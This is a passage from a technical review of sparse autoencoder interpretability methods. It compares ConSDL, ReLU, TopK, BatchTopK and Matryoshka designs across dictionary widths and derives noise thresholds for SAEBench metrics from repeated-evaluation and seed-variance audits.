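*Beyond SAEs*, also from October 2026, proposes ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input. The study compares ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two language models. All four models have 768-dimensional activations, and the dictionary widths are 4, 8 and 16 times that (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288). Each configuration has three training seeds.

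ConSDL is evaluated mainly on consistency, meaning whether runs with different seeds learn the same latents. Averaged over all settings, its matched decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the six baselines. The paper reports that this advantage persists across the widths and is greatest at the largest width, an expansion factor of 16, so the average understates the gain there and overstates it at some smaller width. ConSDL's average lead over the strongest baseline on this measure is only 1.9%, which is weak evidence that it would beat that baseline at every width.

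The paper's synthetic data, where the true features are known, show a clear reversal. The table compares ReLU and TopK on explained variance and on how well they recover the features' directions and activations. Each example has about 60 active features, all features are equally common, and the SAE always has as many latents as there are features.

| Features and latents | Directions, ReLU | Directions, TopK | Activations, ReLU | Activations, TopK | Explained variance, ReLU | Explained variance, TopK |
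|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.659 | 0.812 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.611 | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.555 | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.403 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.157 | 0.023 | 0.268 | 0.400 |

TopK recovers the true activations better than ReLU at the smallest size but worse at the other three. TopK explains more variance than ReLU at every size except 9,216. At 12,288, TopK reconstructs the data better than ReLU but recovers almost none of the true activations.

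TopK's advantage at width 3,072 comes from the encoder. When the researchers kept the decoders but optimized the activations for each input, ReLU scored 0.975 and TopK 0.947. The experiment doesn't isolate width, because the number of true features grows with the dictionary. The larger problems are harder, and ReLU performs better on them than TopK up to a certain size.

The probing scores in the main text are for an expansion factor of 16 and an L0 of about 128. When the probe uses one latent, Matryoshka scores 0.72 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.73 and 0.75. On the image model CLIP, Matryoshka scores 0.42 and BatchTopK 0.45. Matryoshka's probing lead on Gemma therefore does not carry over to these models. Expansion factor alone probably doesn't explain this, because the two Gemma dictionaries have expansion factors of 7 and 28, and 16 lies between them.

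### How large a change has to be

Some of these changes in order are small enough to be noise. Chanin measured one source of noise by running each SAEBench evaluation five times on the same 65k SAE from Gemma Scope with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores must come from the evaluation itself. He repeated this on three other public SAEs, including a 16k one for the same layer.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a score over the five runs. If two SAEs are evaluated once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. At the usual 95% level, the smallest reliable difference is

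$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For single-latent probing, $s$ is 0.009 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is 0.083, almost as large as the average TPP score of 0.094.

A width interaction involves four scores instead of two. If their errors are independent and equally large, this raises the standard deviation to $2s$ and the threshold to $2.78 \times 2s \approx 5.55\,s$, about 1.41 times the threshold for a single gap. The threshold is then 0.05 for single-latent probing and 0.117 for TPP with 50 latents.

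Showing a reversal also requires that both gaps exceed the single-gap threshold, in opposite directions. For single-latent probing, a lead of 0.06 that becomes a deficit of 0.01 is a reliable interaction, but the deficit could easily be noise.

The next table applies the test to Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK in the Gemma SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues. SCR and TPP use 20 latents. Since $s$ differs between the 16k and 65k SAEs in Chanin's audit, the thresholds use the larger $s$ for each metric.

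| Metric | L0 | Lead at 16k | Lead at 65k | Change | Threshold for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, k = 1 | 80 | +0.041 | +0.051 | +0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probing, k = 1 | 160 | +0.081 | +0.032 | −0.049 | 0.050 |
| Automated interpretability | 80 | +0.028 | −0.011 | −0.039 | 0.022 |
| Automated interpretability | 160 | +0.027 | +0.025 | −0.002 | 0.022 |
| RAVEL | 80 | −0.013 | +0.023 | +0.036 | 0.017 |
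| RAVEL | 160 | −0.009 | +0.005 | +0.014 | 0.017 |
| SCR | 80 | +0.105 | +0.172 | +0.067 | 0.061 |
| SCR | 160 | +0.114 | +0.150 | +0.036 | 0.061 |
| TPP | 80 | +0.091 | +0.072 | −0.019 | 0.117 |
| TPP | 160 | +0.117 | +0.091 | −0.026 | 0.117 |
| Absorption | 80 | +0.086 | +0.230 | +0.144 | Not measured |
| Absorption | 160 | +0.003 | +0.063 | +0.060 | Not measured |

Of the ten changes that have a threshold, three exceed it, all at an L0 of 80. Evaluation noise alone would produce about one such result in every 20 tests.

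RAVEL is the only metric on which the data pass the stricter test for a reversal. Matryoshka trails by 0.013 at 16k, just above the single-gap threshold of 0.012. On automated interpretability, the change at an L0 of 80 is reliable, but Matryoshka's deficit of 0.011 at 65k is below the single-gap threshold of 0.016. Its lead therefore disappears, but there is no good evidence that BatchTopK is better at 65k. At an L0 of 160 the lead hardly changes, so the effect of width on this comparison seems to depend on sparsity.

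ReLU's vanishing RAVEL deficit passes the interaction test easily. The gap changes by 0.078, more than four times the threshold.

### What the audit leaves of Matryoshka's lead

SCR and TPP account for two of Matryoshka's five wins at 65k, and for two of its three outright wins at 16k. Chanin advises against both metrics because they failed several checks. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fall as an SAE trains, which would mean training makes the SAE worse. With the usual 10 latents, SCR still falls during training for both of the BatchTopK SAEs he tested. On synthetic data, SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP with 10 latents is essentially uncorrelated with how well the SAEs recover the true directions.

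With these two metrics left out, absorption is the only one on which Matryoshka beats every other design outright at 16k and an L0 of 80. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, because it measures one specific fault instead of overall quality, so it has no noise threshold. But Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on absorption is larger at 65k than at 16k in all six comparisons, which cover two L0 levels and the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million, 50 million and 500 million randomly chosen tokens.

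The audit provides little evidence on how reliability depends on width, because all the language-model SAEs that Chanin trained for it have 32,768 latents and all the synthetic ones have 4,096. It shows which metrics can distinguish BatchTopK from Matryoshka at 32,768 latents, but those metrics might fail at 4k, where the designs may be more alike. Only the repeated evaluations of public SAEs cover two widths for the same model and layer. There, single-latent probing is about twice as noisy at 65k as at 16k, while RAVEL is noisier at 16k.

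### Variation between training runs

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating an evaluation on the same SAE. The variation between SAEs trained from different random seeds can be much larger.

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and split the variance of each score into three parts. For single-latent probing, the choice of variant explained 5% of the variance, the training seed 71%, and differences between checkpoints of the same run 24%. If the variation between checkpoints is about as large as the evaluation noise, including training seeds roughly quadruples the total variance and so doubles the standard deviation. The threshold for a change in the gap then rises from 0.05 to about 0.10, and none of the probing changes above is close to that.

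For RAVEL, seed explained 26% of the variance and checkpoint 49%, so the same reasoning raises the thresholds by about a quarter. The change of 0.036 at an L0 of 80 still exceeds its threshold, but Matryoshka's deficit of 0.013 at 16k no longer does. The RAVEL result is therefore evidence of an interaction between architecture and width, but not of a reversal. These adjustments are rough because they rest on three seeds and variants of a single design.

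The SAEs trained on less data give another reason for caution about the RAVEL reversal. Ghosh and colleagues found the same reversal with 50 million tokens, where Matryoshka goes from 0.016 behind at 16k to 0.044 ahead at 65k. But with 25 million tokens Matryoshka leads at both widths, and with 5 million it leads at 16k and trails at 65k.

Probing results are even less stable. At 16k and an L0 of 80, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK is 0.023 with 5 million training tokens, −0.044 with 25 million, 0.047 with 50 million and 0.041 with 500 million. The winner changes twice at the same width, and three of the four gaps exceed the 0.035 threshold. Between the 25-million-token SAEs at 16k and the 500-million-token SAEs at 65k, a deficit of 0.044 becomes a lead of 0.051. This could be mistaken for a reversal caused by width, but Matryoshka already leads by 0.041 at 16k with 500 million tokens.

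Training several SAEs per design and width reduces the problem. With three seeds each, the threshold for a change in the gap is about 2.7 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 0.018 for single-latent probing, twice the evaluation noise, the threshold falls back to about 0.05. Comparing two designs at two widths and one sparsity level this way requires 12 SAEs.

A less noisy metric also helps. SAEBench now includes a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five. Its evaluation noise for a single latent is 0.001 at widths of both 16k and 65k, so a change in the gap of about 0.006 would exceed it. In Chanin's test with three seeds, this was one of the few metrics that reliably distinguished the Matryoshka variants.
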